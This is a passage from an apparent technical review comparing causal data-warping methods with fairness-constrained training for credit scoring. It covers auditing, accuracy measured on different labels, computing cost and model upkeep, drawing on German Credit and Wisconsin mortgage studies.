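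This failure shows up as a gap between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, when comparisons on each single attribute show none. One possible remedy is to treat each combination as its own group and warp all the groups to one reference, but the groups quickly become small. Two genders, three racial categories and two age bands make twelve groups, which would average 83 people each in a data set of 1,000. The lender would then have to merge some groups or accept wide intervals.

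### What an auditor can test

Bothmann and colleagues insist that group fairness measures can neither prove nor disprove that their method works. They are right that passing checks based on these measures proves little. Suppose a lender replaced each woman's record with that of a random man of her age. The groups would match on every measure, but a woman who had saved more than other women would lose her advantage. Residual-based warping also raised the average number of checks passed from 0.4 to 4.0 out of five even when it used the wrong graph.

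A failed check is more informative than Leininger and colleagues allow. They prove that demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold in a fair world without resolving variables. If warped data violate one of these criteria by more than chance can explain, the data approximate that world poorly. The false positive ratio under the wrong graph was such a violation, at 0.71 compared with 1.00 in the true fair world. The auditor has to compute the fairness measures with warped labels, because the recorded labels still contain the original gap. Leininger and colleagues also propose a check that adds a fairness penalty during training.

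An auditor can detect the random replacement of records by comparing how women rank before and after warping. Among women of the same age, those with the largest recorded loan amounts should still have the largest amounts after warping.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) offers a way to audit decisions rather than the warped data. It extends a method that Jose Alvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri published in 2023. Suppose a woman with small savings complains that a lender discriminated against her by rejecting her request for 2,000. A traditional test would compare her with men who also have small savings and asked for about 2,000. Counterfactual situation testing first uses a causal model to estimate what her values would be if she were a man, say larger savings and a request for 2,400, and then looks for men with similar records. If the lender approved 70% of these men but only 30% of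 the women with records like hers, the difference supports her complaint.

This audit needs no warped labels and compares decisions about real people. But it still depends on a causal graph, and using the lender's own graph could repeat the lender's mistake. An auditor should also run the audit with at least one other defensible graph.

Finally, an auditor can test the warping software on a disadvantage of known size. They could take only the men's records, assign a random third of them to an invented group, and lower that group's savings by a fixed rule. Warping should restore savings close to the recorded ones, and the auditor can measure the error for each man. Repeating the test with smaller invented groups would show how many people the method needs. The test measures the estimation error on the lender's own data, but it can't validate the graph for real women.

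## Accuracy compared with fairness constraints in training

A lender that wants equal scores for women and men can also leave its data unchanged and add a fairness constraint to the training, which is the main alternative to warping. How much accuracy either approach loses depends on which labels researchers use to measure it, and studies differ in that choice.

### A price on the gap

Training normally picks the model with the smallest loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. Leininger and colleagues add a penalty for the difference between the groups' average scores:

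loss + λ × |women's average score − men's average score|

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes the gap. When λ is zero, training includes no fairness penalty. As λ rises, training reduces the gap further, even if predictions get worse.

Take the earlier savings example, in which 60% of women and 20% of men have small savings, and 60% of people with small savings repay, compared with 80% of everyone else. Suppose there are as many women as men, the model sees only savings, and the loss is the average squared error. Training then gives these scores:

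| λ | Score with small savings | Score with larger savings | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

Without gender as an input, the model can close the gap only by ignoring savings, which adds 0.0096 to the average squared error. If it is given gender as well, it can add 0.04 to every woman's score and subtract 0.04 from every man's. This closes the gap while still using savings, and adds only 0.0016 to the error. Warping also needs each applicant's gender, so a fair comparison has to let both methods use gender.

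Instead of adding a penalty for unfairness, weighted by λ, a developer can set a limit, for example that groups' average scores may differ by at most 0.02. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) favour limits because developers can understand them directly but must find a suitable λ by trial for each data set. One of their tests, on census data from Virginia, aimed for a neural network's average loss to be similar across five marital-status groups. The network trained with a penalty met this goal on the training data but eventually missed it for divorced people on new records.

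### Refitting a classifier with new weights

Agarwal and colleagues developed a widely used method for yes-or-no decisions in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). It works with any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each record. For demographic parity, a simplified version goes like this:

1. Train a classifier and measure the gap in approval rates.
2. If men are ahead, raise the price of that gap.
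3. Convert the price into new weights and train the classifier again.
4. Repeat many times, then combine the classifiers.

Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, a wrong prediction adds 1 to the loss, and the multiplier on the fairness constraint is 0.1. Approving a woman then subtracts 0.2 from the loss, and approving a man adds 0.2. Women who repaid and men who defaulted therefore get a weight of 1.2, while women who defaulted and men who repaid get 0.8.

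When the constraint weight is above 0.5, the bonus exceeds the penalty for an error. Training then treats women who defaulted as if they had repaid, and men who repaid as if they had defaulted. A strong constraint can therefore change labels too, although the developer never sees a changed table.

The result is usually a random mixture of classifiers. If one classifier's approval rate is six percentage points higher for men and another's is two points higher for women, using the first for a random quarter of applicants and the second for the rest makes the rates equal on average. Two identical applicants can then receive different decisions, as they can with fairadapt's random draws.

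### One equation in the linear case

Warping and constraints are closest in a simple linear model. Plečko and Meinshausen consider data in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. The score is also a weighted sum, with a coefficient α_A for being a woman and a coefficient αⱼ for each feature j. They prove that their fairness condition, under which changing someone's gender while keeping their ranks leaves the score unchanged, then implies a single equation:

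α_A + Σⱼ αⱼtⱼ = 0

Here tⱼ is the effect of gender on feature j along paths that avoid resolving variables. To find it, multiply the coefficients along each path and add up the results. (The 2019 preprint by Plečko and Meinshausen subtracts α_A, but the published version correctly adds it.)

For example, suppose that being a woman lowers savings by 2 thousand and directly lowers the loan amount by 0.5 thousand. Each thousand in savings raises the loan amount by 0.25 thousand, so the total effect of gender on the loan amount is −0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = −1 thousand. If the score rises by 0.03 per thousand in savings and falls by 0.01 per thousand borrowed, these differences lower women's scores by 0.03 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.05. The equation therefore requires α_A = 0.05. If savings were a resolving variable, only the direct effect on the loan amount would count, and α_A would be −0.005.

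Warping women's data toward men's has the same result. It raises each woman's savings by 2 and her loan amount by 1, which adds 0.05 to her score. A least-squares model that uses gender as an input and is constrained to give both groups the same average score would also keep the coefficients for savings and loan amount, because they come from comparisons within each group. Its scores would differ from the warped model's only in their average, which would be the population's instead of the men's.

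In this case, the two models rank all applicants in the same order, so they have the same AUC on any set of labels. A difference in AUC must come from something the simple model leaves out, such as curved relationships, yes-or-no variables, estimation errors or a rule against using gender when scoring.

### Why the conflict disappears in the fair world

Leininger and colleagues argue that in the fair world, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold with no loss of accuracy. Gender has no causal effect on anything else in that world, so every combination of savings, loan amount and repayment is equally common among women and men. A model that uses only these features makes the same predictions and the same errors equally often in both groups. Knowing an applicant's gender would not improve its predictions, so even the most accurate model satisfies all three measures.

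Their proof needs care at one step. They derive equalized odds from two separate facts, that the target is independent of gender and that the prediction is too. In general, this is not enough:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good risks | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Approvals | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Approvals among good risks | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Approvals among bad risks | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

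The base rates and approval rates match, but the model correctly classifies 80% of the men who are good risks and 60% of the women who are. The proof requires the target and the prediction to be jointly independent of gender, meaning that each combination of the two is equally common among men and women. This is true in the fair world because gender has no connection to any other variable in the graph, so the conclusion holds there. But warped data are only an estimate of that world. Each column could have the same distribution for men and women while the error rates still differ, as in the table.

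The theorem also depends on using fair-world labels. In *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit for cases where the base rates differ. For yes-or-no decisions, it is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger gap in error rates) / difference in base rates

A group's TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, and TPR minus FPR measures how well the model separates good risks from bad ones in that group. The larger gap in error rates is the difference between the groups' TPRs or the difference between their FPRs, whichever is larger.

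In the Wisconsin mortgage data, lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. If a model approves both groups at the same rate and its true positive rate is 30 percentage points above its false positive rate, at least one of its error rates on the recorded labels must differ between the groups by at least 19.3 × 0.30, or 5.8 points.

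Warping the labels removes this limit because it makes the base rates equal, but warping the features doesn't. The claim that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy therefore depends on whether the warped labels are the right ones to predict.

### The penalty test

Leininger and colleagues tested the argument on 25 simulated data sets, each with a known fair world. They trained boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on the recorded data. They looked for the smallest penalty λ that kept the gap in average scores below 0.01, then trained 11 models with penalties rising in equal steps from zero to that value. They measured each model's AUC on four versions of the test data: recorded, fair-world, warped with fairadapt, and warped with the residual-based method.

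As the penalty rose, AUC fell on the recorded data and rose on the other three datasets. Leininger and colleagues conclude that both warping methods approximated the fair world.

The rise on the true fair-world data is good evidence that a constraint can move a model trained on biased data in the right direction, since these models never trained on warped data. The rise on the warped data is weaker evidence because equal base rates alone can produce it. Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women repay, and a model gives every man the same score and every woman the same lower score. With equal group sizes, its AUC is 0.62. If the lender changes enough women's labels to raise their rate to 80%, the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance, even if it picks those women at random. Testing on warped data can therefore show whether warping removed the gap in repayment rates, but it can easily fail to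 show whether warping changed the right labels.

Leininger and colleagues also trained unpenalized models on each version of the data and tested them on the same version. The average AUC was 0.887 on recorded data, 0.897 in the fair world, 0.886 with fairadapt and 0.893 with residuals. These averages differ by at most 0.011, which is similar to the standard deviations across simulations (0.006 to 0.013). The demographic parity score, which is 1 minus the gap between the groups, rose from 0.825 on recorded data to 0.982 with either method. Predictive parity was already high at 0.986 and fell slightly, to 0.975 with fairadapt and 0.971 with residuals.

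### The Wisconsin mortgages

The real-data experiment used 83,808 mortgage applications from 2022, 5.2% of them from Black applicants. Leininger and colleagues again trained and tested an unpenalized model on each version of the data. A fairness score of 1 means no gap.

| | Recorded data | fairadapt | Residual-based warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.809 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| False positive rates | 0.840 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
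| False negative rates | 0.823 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Predictive parity | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

All four fairness scores improved greatly, while AUC hardly changed. This is an advantage over a constraint that aims only at demographic parity, which can leave the other gaps in place. But like the accuracies for the German Credit data, the three AUC values come from different sets of labels, so we can't use them to tell how much accuracy a lender would gain or lose by switching models.

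The AUC also had little room to change. It compares each approved applicant with each rejected one, and in about 88% of these pairs in the recorded data, both applicants are white. Warping does not alter white applicants' records. Even if the method treated Black applicants poorly, the overall AUC might have fallen only slightly, so an AUC for Black applicants alone would be more informative.

The penalty test gave the same pattern as in the simulation, with small changes in AUC. Without a penalty, the gap in average scores was about 20 percentage points on recorded data and about 15 on warped data. Since warping had made the features similar across the groups, the model probably used race itself. If so, much of the improvement on warped data may have come from the penalty reducing the weight of the race column, which a developer could have left out.

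Directly comparing the accuracy of a model trained with fairness constraints and one trained on warped data would require testing both on the same labels. The simulation provided suitable labels from the true fair world, but the reported AUCs for models trained on warped data were calculated using warped labels.

### The circularity objection

Leininger and colleagues maintain that performance is meaningful only when developers train and test on pre-processed data. But the developer decides what the labels should have been, produces them, and then measures how well a model predicts them, so high accuracy may be weak evidence that the labels are right.

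In an extreme case, a lender could replace every woman's label with the prediction of the men's model, rounded to yes or no. Another model could then predict the women's labels almost perfectly, because they would no longer contain any random variation. Its accuracy would rise, although the lender would have learned nothing new about repayment.

Defenders of warping can reply that recorded labels are not neutral either. If loan officers were biased, a model that repeats their bias will score as more accurate when tested on their decisions. This is a good reason to distrust recorded decisions as a test, but it doesn't make warped labels a good test, because they also contain someone's judgement about who deserved a loan.

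A simulation avoids the circularity when a separate process generates its fair-world labels, as in the fair-world part of the penalty test. On real data, a researcher needs labels that neither the biased decision-makers nor the warping method produced.

### When a constraint improves accuracy

The idea that biased labels can make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict is older than the fair-world argument. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan compared accuracy on biased labels with accuracy on simulated fair ones. According to Leininger and colleagues, fairness and accuracy improved together on the fair labels.

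Blum and Stangl (2020), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that training with a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the best classifier from biased records. They find that equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, is the most effective constraint. Suppose that 50 of 100 women are good risks, and that 40 of the good risks and 5 of the bad ones have a steady income. The same is true of 100 men. Past officers judged the men correctly but recorded a random half of the good risks among women as bad.

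Only 20 of the 45 women with a steady income now have a good label, so an unconstrained model that sees gender rejects all 45. The constrained model approves 80% of the men with good labels and must approve as large a share of the women with good labels, so it approves all 45.

| Decision for the 100 women | Correct on recorded labels | Correct in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Reject all | 75 | 50 |
| Approve those with a steady income | 70 | 85 |

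The constraint actually adds 35 correct predictions, although it appears to lose five when measured against the recorded labels. It works because the officers' errors were random among the good risks. The women who kept their good labels are therefore representative of all the good risks, and the true positive rate measured on them is still correct. If the officers had mainly misjudged good risks without a steady income, the constraint would be based on a misleading rate.

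Warping would help here too. Among people with a steady income, it would raise the women's share of good labels from 20 of 45 to the men's 40 of 45. A model trained on those labels would approve the same women as a model trained with the constraint. So the evidence that biased labels hide the benefits of fairness supports both methods and doesn't favour warping over constraints.

Lenders and Calders studied this question with real data in 2023. They used records of high-school students that included whether each had passed an exam, and asked people to estimate the students' performance from short descriptions. The estimates provided a second, biased set of labels, so researchers can train a model on them and test it on the actual results. They found that some fairness methods that looked good in the usual tests did not predict the actual results well.

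Accuracy on actual exam results is a better test than accuracy on self-made labels, but a narrower one than comparison with the fair world. Exam results avoid the raters' bias, yet they still contain any effect of unequal schooling, which warping is also meant to remove. A method could therefore do poorly on these labels because it corrects for more than the raters' errors.

### Comparisons on the same recorded labels

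If a label records an event such as repayment, a lender has good reason to care about accuracy on the recorded labels. Plečko and Meinshausen compared fairadapt with Agarwal and colleagues' method, reweighting, and models with no fairness correction. Their procedure adapts labels only for training, so they appear to have measured accuracy on recorded test labels.

The experiments used census data on whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars and COMPAS data on reoffending, with 20 random splits each. On the census data, no method beat fairadapt on both accuracy and the gap in positive predictions between groups. On COMPAS, reweighting did slightly better than fairadapt, which was about level with the method of Agarwal and colleagues at that method's loosest setting.

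These results show that fairadapt can compete, but the comparison wasn't entirely even. Plečko and Meinshausen kept only white people in the census data and matched the ages of women and men to make the data fit the causal graph. This reduced the data from 48,842 people to 26,052 and removed complications that a lender would still face. The two rival fairness methods used logistic regression, while the uncorrected models were random forests, so some differences could come from the learning algorithm.

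*A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (Lazri, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) describes a method related to warping that did much better when compared with fairness penalties. The method moves each group's features toward those of the whole population. It first trains an ordinary model and matches each group's scores to the population's by rank. It then pairs each person with someone in the population who has the matching score. For a new applicant, it finds the ten most similar people in the applicant's group and replaces the applicant's features with a weighted average of the features of those people's matches. The method leaves the labels unchanged and needs no causal graph.

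Lazri and colleagues compared this with two penalties on the difference between the groups' score distributions, one using a version of the earthmover distance and the other using KL divergence. The table gives their results for logistic regression on recorded labels. The gap is the difference in positive prediction rates, averaged over all thresholds.

| Data and method | Accuracy | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
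| Census income, no correction | 84.6% | 0.901 | 0.186 |
| Census income, transformed features | 81.8% | 0.860 | 0.008 |
| Census income, earthmover penalty | 82.2% | 0.847 | 0.007 |
| Census income, KL penalty | 81.1% | 0.830 | 0.014 |
| COMPAS, no correction | 68.4% | 0.740 | 0.150 |
| COMPAS, transformed features | 67.1% | 0.718 | 0.017 |
| COMPAS, earthmover penalty | 56.9% | 0.588 | 0.017 |
| COMPAS, KL penalty | 55.3% | 0.554 | 0.022 |
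| Bar exam, no correction | 89.7% | 0.869 | 0.197 |
| Bar exam, transformed features | 89.1% | 0.818 | 0.007 |
| Bar exam, earthmover penalty | 88.9% | 0.712 | 0.007 |
| Bar exam, KL penalty | 88.9% | 0.630 | 0.005 |

The transformation lost far less AUC than the penalised models did at a similar gap, especially on COMPAS and the bar exam. This difference isn't visible in accuracy on the bar exam data because 88.9% of the people in the test set passed, and the penalised models reached 88.9% accuracy by predicting that everyone would pass.

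But the transformation uses each person's group when it prepares the test data, and the penalised models are never given the group. As in the savings example, a penalised model without that information may have to ignore useful features. COMPAS has few features, so this restriction probably reduces accuracy most there. The study makes a good case for using the protected attribute when scoring, but its comparison doesn't separate the benefit of doing so from that of transforming features.

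The transformation also preserved differences between people in the same group better than the penalties did. Suppose a model gives two men scores of 0.75 and 0.50, and two women 0.50 and 0.25. Lowering the first man's score to 0.25 would give both groups the same scores, but he would now score below the other man instead of above him. Lazri and colleagues counted the pairs within each group whose difference in scores changed by more than a set tolerance. When the gaps between groups were similar, the penalties generally changed more pairs. This reordering within groups also explains part of the penalties' loss in AUC.

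In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Cruz and Hardt tested thousands of models on several tabular data sets to compare methods that try to equalise error rates between groups. None of the methods they could evaluate beat simply training the most accurate model available and then adjusting its decision thresholds for each group. They trace many earlier claims of improvement to comparisons between methods that used different underlying models or were allowed different remaining gaps in error rates. The use of different underlying models may also affect the comparison by Plečko and Meinshausen.

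### How well constraints work now

Recent tests are fairly favourable to constraints when the goal is to predict recorded labels. Matsui Smola and Smola computed how much predictive signal a model can keep at each level of unfairness, using census income data, COMPAS and income data from California. Their best rules set separate, partly random thresholds for each group. The method of Agarwal and colleagues came close to this best result when the permitted gap was small. Most methods that learn new features without group information fell well below it.

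They did not include fairadapt or residual-based warping, and they place causal fairness outside their scope. Still, any study of warping should use their result as a standard. If a constrained model is already close to the best result on recorded labels, warping can't improve much on it by that measure. The case for warping then has to rest on its different labels, its treatment of resolving variables or its explanations for individuals.

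Training with fairness constraints is less well established for neural networks. Kliachkin and colleagues tested four algorithms on census data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with race simplified to white and non-white. The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average losses. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Test error | Difference in positive predictions | Difference in error rates |
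|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Stochastic ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |

Three of the algorithms improved both measures of fairness but raised the error rate by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The switching subgradient method stayed closest to the original accuracy and satisfied its training constraint best, but it made both fairness measures slightly worse. Equal average losses do not guarantee equal predictions, so a developer has to constrain the quantity that matters or check it after training.

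Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between the ten runs of each method. Kliachkin and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has a mathematical guarantee for their general problem, in which the network's loss has many local minima and the developer can only estimate the constraint from samples. A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using logistic regression or boosted trees with the method of Agarwal and colleagues.

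### Whether causal fairness can leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (2022). They prove that when decision policies satisfy common causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone who values both good outcomes and diversity would prefer. In college admissions, for example, another policy could admit a class that is both better prepared and more diverse.

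A lending example shows how warping could lead to such a result. Suppose a lender can make one more loan and must choose between two women. The first has a 70% chance of repaying in the actual world and a warped score of 0.75. The second has a 60% chance and a warped score of 0.80, because gender has reduced her savings more than the first woman's. A lender using the warped scores would pick the second woman. Picking the first would give the same number of loans to women and a better chance of repayment, so anyone who judges the policy by these two results would prefer it.

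Supporters of the fair world can reply that a lower chance of repaying caused by gender should not count against the second woman. The theorem assumes that people judge decisions by their actual results, which these supporters dispute. But their reply is weaker when the loan can do harm, since the second woman is also more likely to be left with a debt she can't repay.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also show that under one prominent definition of fairness, a college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability. Roughly, the definition requires a person's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the versions of them that might have existed in another group. If these versions could have any grades, the average for the applicant with the highest chance can be that high only if every version has the same chance, so grades can't affect admission.

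Fairadapt avoids this extreme result by assuming that people keep their ranks. For continuous features, each person then has only one counterpart in the reference group, and better-ranked applicants can still get higher scores. How convincing this approach is depends on the reasons for assuming that ranks are preserved.

The theorem shows that a better policy exists, but the improvement could be small. A lender can estimate its size by counting the women and men its warped model approves, then selecting the same number of each by their forecast chance of repayment in the actual world. If the warped selection leads to 880 expected repayments per 1,000 loans and the other to 885, the warped order results in five fewer expected repayments. If the difference is 50, the lender needs a much stronger reason to prefer the warped order.

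## Computing time and upkeep compared with fairness constraints in training

If a model trained on warped data and one trained under a fairness constraint would serve a lender about equally well, the choice may depend on computing time and upkeep. Warping requires extra models to compute the new values, while a constraint usually requires training the predictor several times.

### Counting the model fits

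In the credit example, residual-based warping changes the loan amount, savings and risk. For each variable, the lender fits one model for women and one for men. These six models and the final predictor make seven in total. With two groups and k warped variables, the total is 2k + 1.

Fitting the group models takes less time than their number suggests, because each uses only that group's records. Fitting one model to the 310 women in the German Credit data and another to the 690 men takes roughly as long as fitting one to all 1,000 people. The lender can also fit all six group models at the same time, since they learn from recorded values. Only the warping has to follow the order of the causal graph. If the lender trains its predictor on recorded data and warps features only when scoring, it can skip the two risk models, which leaves five models to fit.

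A lender using a penalty must fit the model once for each penalty strength it tries. Leininger and colleagues used 11 strengths in their penalty test. A lender with a fixed limit on the gap can search more efficiently by testing the middle of a range of strengths, discarding half of the range and repeating. This works because the gap in the training data never grows as the penalty rises, provided that each fit finds the best solution. Seven fits narrow the range to 1/128 of its original width.

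As the algorithm in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows, the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues fits one classifier per round, so 50 rounds require 50 fits. The lender also has to store all 50 classifiers to make predictions, as *FIFA* (2022) notes. Developers with large models therefore prefer a grid search, which tries a fixed list of penalty weights for unfairness and keeps one classifier.

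| Method | Fits in the credit example | Models kept for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-based warping | 7 | 5 |
| Penalty with 11 strengths | 11 | 1 |
| Reductions method with 50 rounds | 50 | up to 50 |

With four racial groups, warping the same three variables takes 12 group models and one predictor. A grid search becomes much harder because the lender has to set penalty weights for three gaps instead of one, and trying ten weights for each gap gives 1,000 combinations. Agarwal and colleagues found grid search infeasible on a data set with four groups, although their round-based version still worked. According to Plečko and colleagues, the fairadapt software accepts only protected attributes with two values, so a lender would have to compare each group with the reference group in a separate run.

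### Measured running times

Bothmann and colleagues timed both warping methods on the 1,000 German Credit records, using one core of a 3.4 GHz processor. Residual-based warping took 0.28 seconds and fairadapt took 1.25 seconds. Both times include training a second predictor on the recorded data, which a lender would need only for comparison. Fairadapt was probably slower because it fits forests, which take longer than the simple regressions used in residual-based warping.

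These times are for two warping methods, so they do not show how warping compares with training under fairness constraints. They suggest that warping a small table takes little computing time. If the time grew in proportion to the number of rows, warping the 83,808 Wisconsin mortgage applications would take about 23 seconds with residuals and 105 seconds with fairadapt. A larger causal graph or slower group models would add to this, but Bothmann and colleagues do not expect computing time to be a relevant limitation.

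In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam and colleagues (2021) compared pre-processing with constraints by timing 18 variants of 13 fairness methods on up to 31,000 census records. They used one processor core and subtracted the time an ordinary logistic regression takes. The simplest pre-processing methods, weighted resampling and the column-by-column repair of Feldman and colleagues, were generally faster than most methods that change the training. Causal pre-processing was much slower than either.

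The tests did not include fairadapt or residual-based warping, and the causal methods they did include work differently:

- A method by Zhang and Wu learns a causal graph from the data, then changes the labels as little as possible until the protected attribute no longer affects them. It leaves the features as recorded.
- Capuchin, by Salimi and colleagues, inserts and deletes rows until the label depends on the protected attribute only through features the developer accepts. These features play a role similar to resolving variables. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

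Warping uses the same causal reasoning but avoids the slow steps. It takes the graph as given and fits ordinary prediction models, without searching for a smallest repair. Its running time is therefore likely to be closer to that of Feldman and colleagues' repair, which also matches ranks, with most of the extra time spent fitting the group models. The published times are not enough to confirm this.

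Islam and colleagues found that the running time of several pre-processing methods appeared to grow exponentially as the number of columns rose from two to ten. Training with fairness constraints slowed less than these methods as columns were added, but somewhat more as rows were added. Warping's running time should not grow exponentially with the number of columns, since each additional warped variable adds only two group models, although later models may need more inputs.

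Methods that are not causal can also be slow. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) transforms features to remove information about the protected attribute. The running time of its kernel version, which can handle curved relationships, grows with the cube of the number of records, so twice as many records take eight times as long. The paper therefore leaves this version out of its timing test on census data.

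### Scaling up without a full graph

*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) offers a causal method for larger tables that does not need a complete causal graph. The developer only has to identify the sensitive columns and the other columns that should not influence the decision. It estimates how all the features vary together and how the label depends on the acceptable ones, then draws a new data set from these estimates.

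Most tables have too many combinations of values to estimate each one directly. For example, twenty columns with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations. CausalPre instead divides the table into small, overlapping sets of strongly related columns. It chooses these sets by measuring the relationship between each pair of columns, because thirty columns have only 435 pairs but more than a billion subsets.

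On a census data set with 196,130 rows and 28 columns, CausalPre finished within two minutes on a server with two processors and 256 GB of memory. One version of Capuchin did not finish within eight hours, even with 32 parallel threads. On artificial data with 60 million rows, CausalPre's time and memory use rose steadily as the number of columns grew from 10 to 70, while Capuchin's other version ran out of memory at 20 columns.

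CausalPre is this fast because it solves a different problem from warping. It leaves the relationship between gender and savings in the data. If the lender accepts savings as a reason for a decision, women with small savings still get lower scores. If the lender does not accept savings as a reason, the new labels no longer depend directly on savings for anyone. Either way, CausalPre does not give a woman the savings of a man with the same rank. It also draws new rows at random, so the lender cannot compare one person's scores before and after the change. Its results show that causal pre-processing can handle large tables, but they do not show that warping could work without a graph.

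### Tuning a constraint and changing it later

Fairness constraints require computation beyond the fits in a final run. Kliachkin and colleagues needed preliminary runs to choose the penalty strength in their Virginia experiment, because it affected both how hard the network was to train and how it balanced accuracy against fairness. Algorithms that enforce explicit limits, especially the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, were less sensitive to their settings.

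However, that algorithm has five settings. Kliachkin and colleagues chose the values for each method by comparing results after 60 seconds of training. Trying three values for each setting would take 243 runs, or about four hours at 60 seconds each. A lender could try fewer combinations because the results depend less on the exact values, but it would still need to do some tuning. If it warped the data instead, it could train the same network with an ordinary algorithm and no fairness settings.

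The lender may also want to change the permitted gap after deployment, for instance because a regulator tightens its guidance. Most in-training constraints would then require retraining the model. The method in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) avoids this by preparing the model for later changes. During training, it moves people's features toward the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. According to the paper's theory, relaxing the fairness limit then gains more accuracy.

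After training, the lender can meet a new limit without retraining by adjusting each group's threshold. Finding the thresholds takes about log₂ n passes through n scores, or about 17 passes for 100,000 records. In tests on real data, the method was competitive with in-training constraints. Its initial training is more complicated because it solves one optimisation problem inside another.

Another approach, YOTO, gives a network the desired balance between accuracy and fairness as an extra input. According to Sakata and Fukuchi, such a network typically has to be about twice as wide to match networks trained separately for each balance. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of connections between them, so every prediction takes more computation.

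Warping is in between, because a lender that wants to move women's values only part of the way toward men's can reuse all six group models but has to compute new training data and refit the predictor. A method that avoids retraining could save days with a large neural network, but it would hardly be worth the trouble with a logistic regression, which takes very little time to refit.

### The cost of building a graph

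The largest burden of warping may be the time it requires from people. The five variables in the credit example form ten pairs, and someone has to decide for each pair whether one variable directly affects the other. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, which would take a group of experts about 32 hours at ten minutes per pair, not counting time to address challenges to their conclusions.

Software can help, but there are 29,281 possible causal graphs for five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Discovery algorithms do not check them all, but Zheng and colleagues note that the running time of one common algorithm, Max-Min Hill Climbing, still grows exponentially with the number of columns. Even a fast algorithm would leave some arrows undecided, because different graphs can fit the same data.

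Bothmann and colleagues think a realistic graph is more feasible in banking or medicine, where people know something about how decisions are made, than for complex biological or psychological processes. So a lender may be able to draw the arrows into past loan decisions with some confidence but find it much harder to explain why women and men save different amounts. Testing another graph on a small table takes seconds of computing time, but agreeing on which graph to use can take much longer.

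A fairness constraint does not require a graph, so the lender does not have to justify a claim about every pair of variables. The lender still has to choose a fairness measure and a tolerance, and both choices can be controversial.

### Sharing data between models

Several models can use the same warped data, so the initial computation need not be repeated for each one. Suppose a lender wants to compare ten kinds of model that predict the same risk label. With warping, the lender fits six group models and ten predictors, for a total of 16 fits. Training each of the ten kinds with a fairness penalty at 11 different strengths takes 110 fits.

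The advantage is greater when different organisations train the models. As *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) points out, an organisation can correct data before releasing them, and the recipients can use any learning algorithm, including an old system whose training objective nobody can change. In the paper's tests, however, in-training methods had better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

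Sharing the changed data across models also has limits. Islam and colleagues combined pre-processing with five kinds of model and found that the balance between accuracy and fairness varied considerably. They recommend tuning each model separately on the changed data. Predicting a new target also requires more warping. If the lender wants to predict late payments as well as defaults, it has to add late payments to the graph and fit two more group models before training the new predictor.

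A constraint applies to one trained model and usually to one measure. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) notes that developers typically use the original reductions method with a single fairness definition. If a regulator switched from demographic parity to equalized odds, the lender would have to retrain the model. But a constraint can target whatever the regulator measures, while warping has no setting that equalises error rates on the recorded labels.

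### Keeping the models up to date

Warping adds work after training because a woman's data must be warped before every prediction. In the credit example, the lender runs four group models to warp her amount and savings, then runs the predictor. This takes very little time with simple regressions, but every system that uses the predictor also needs the group models, the stored residuals and each applicant's gender.

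The group models also become outdated. In the earlier example of five women and five men, a 30-year-old woman who asked for 2,000 received a warped amount of 2,400. Suppose prices rise and everyone asks for 10% more. She now asks for 2,200, but the old female model still predicts 2,300, so her residual is −100. Her rank is still 0.4, and her warped amount is still 2,400. A man of her age with the same rank now asks for 2,640, which the lender uses without warping. Part of the gap has returned because the group models were fitted to the old population.

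The old models can also overcorrect, because they will keep raising women's savings values even if women's actual savings catch up with men's. The lender therefore has to check regularly whether women's warped values still match men's recorded ones.

The lender can update the amount and savings models as soon as enough new applications arrive, because these models don't use repayment labels. It can't update the risk models and the predictor until it knows who has repaid, which may take years. If several teams use the same warped data, they have to coordinate updates, because a predictor trained on one version may not work properly with values from another.

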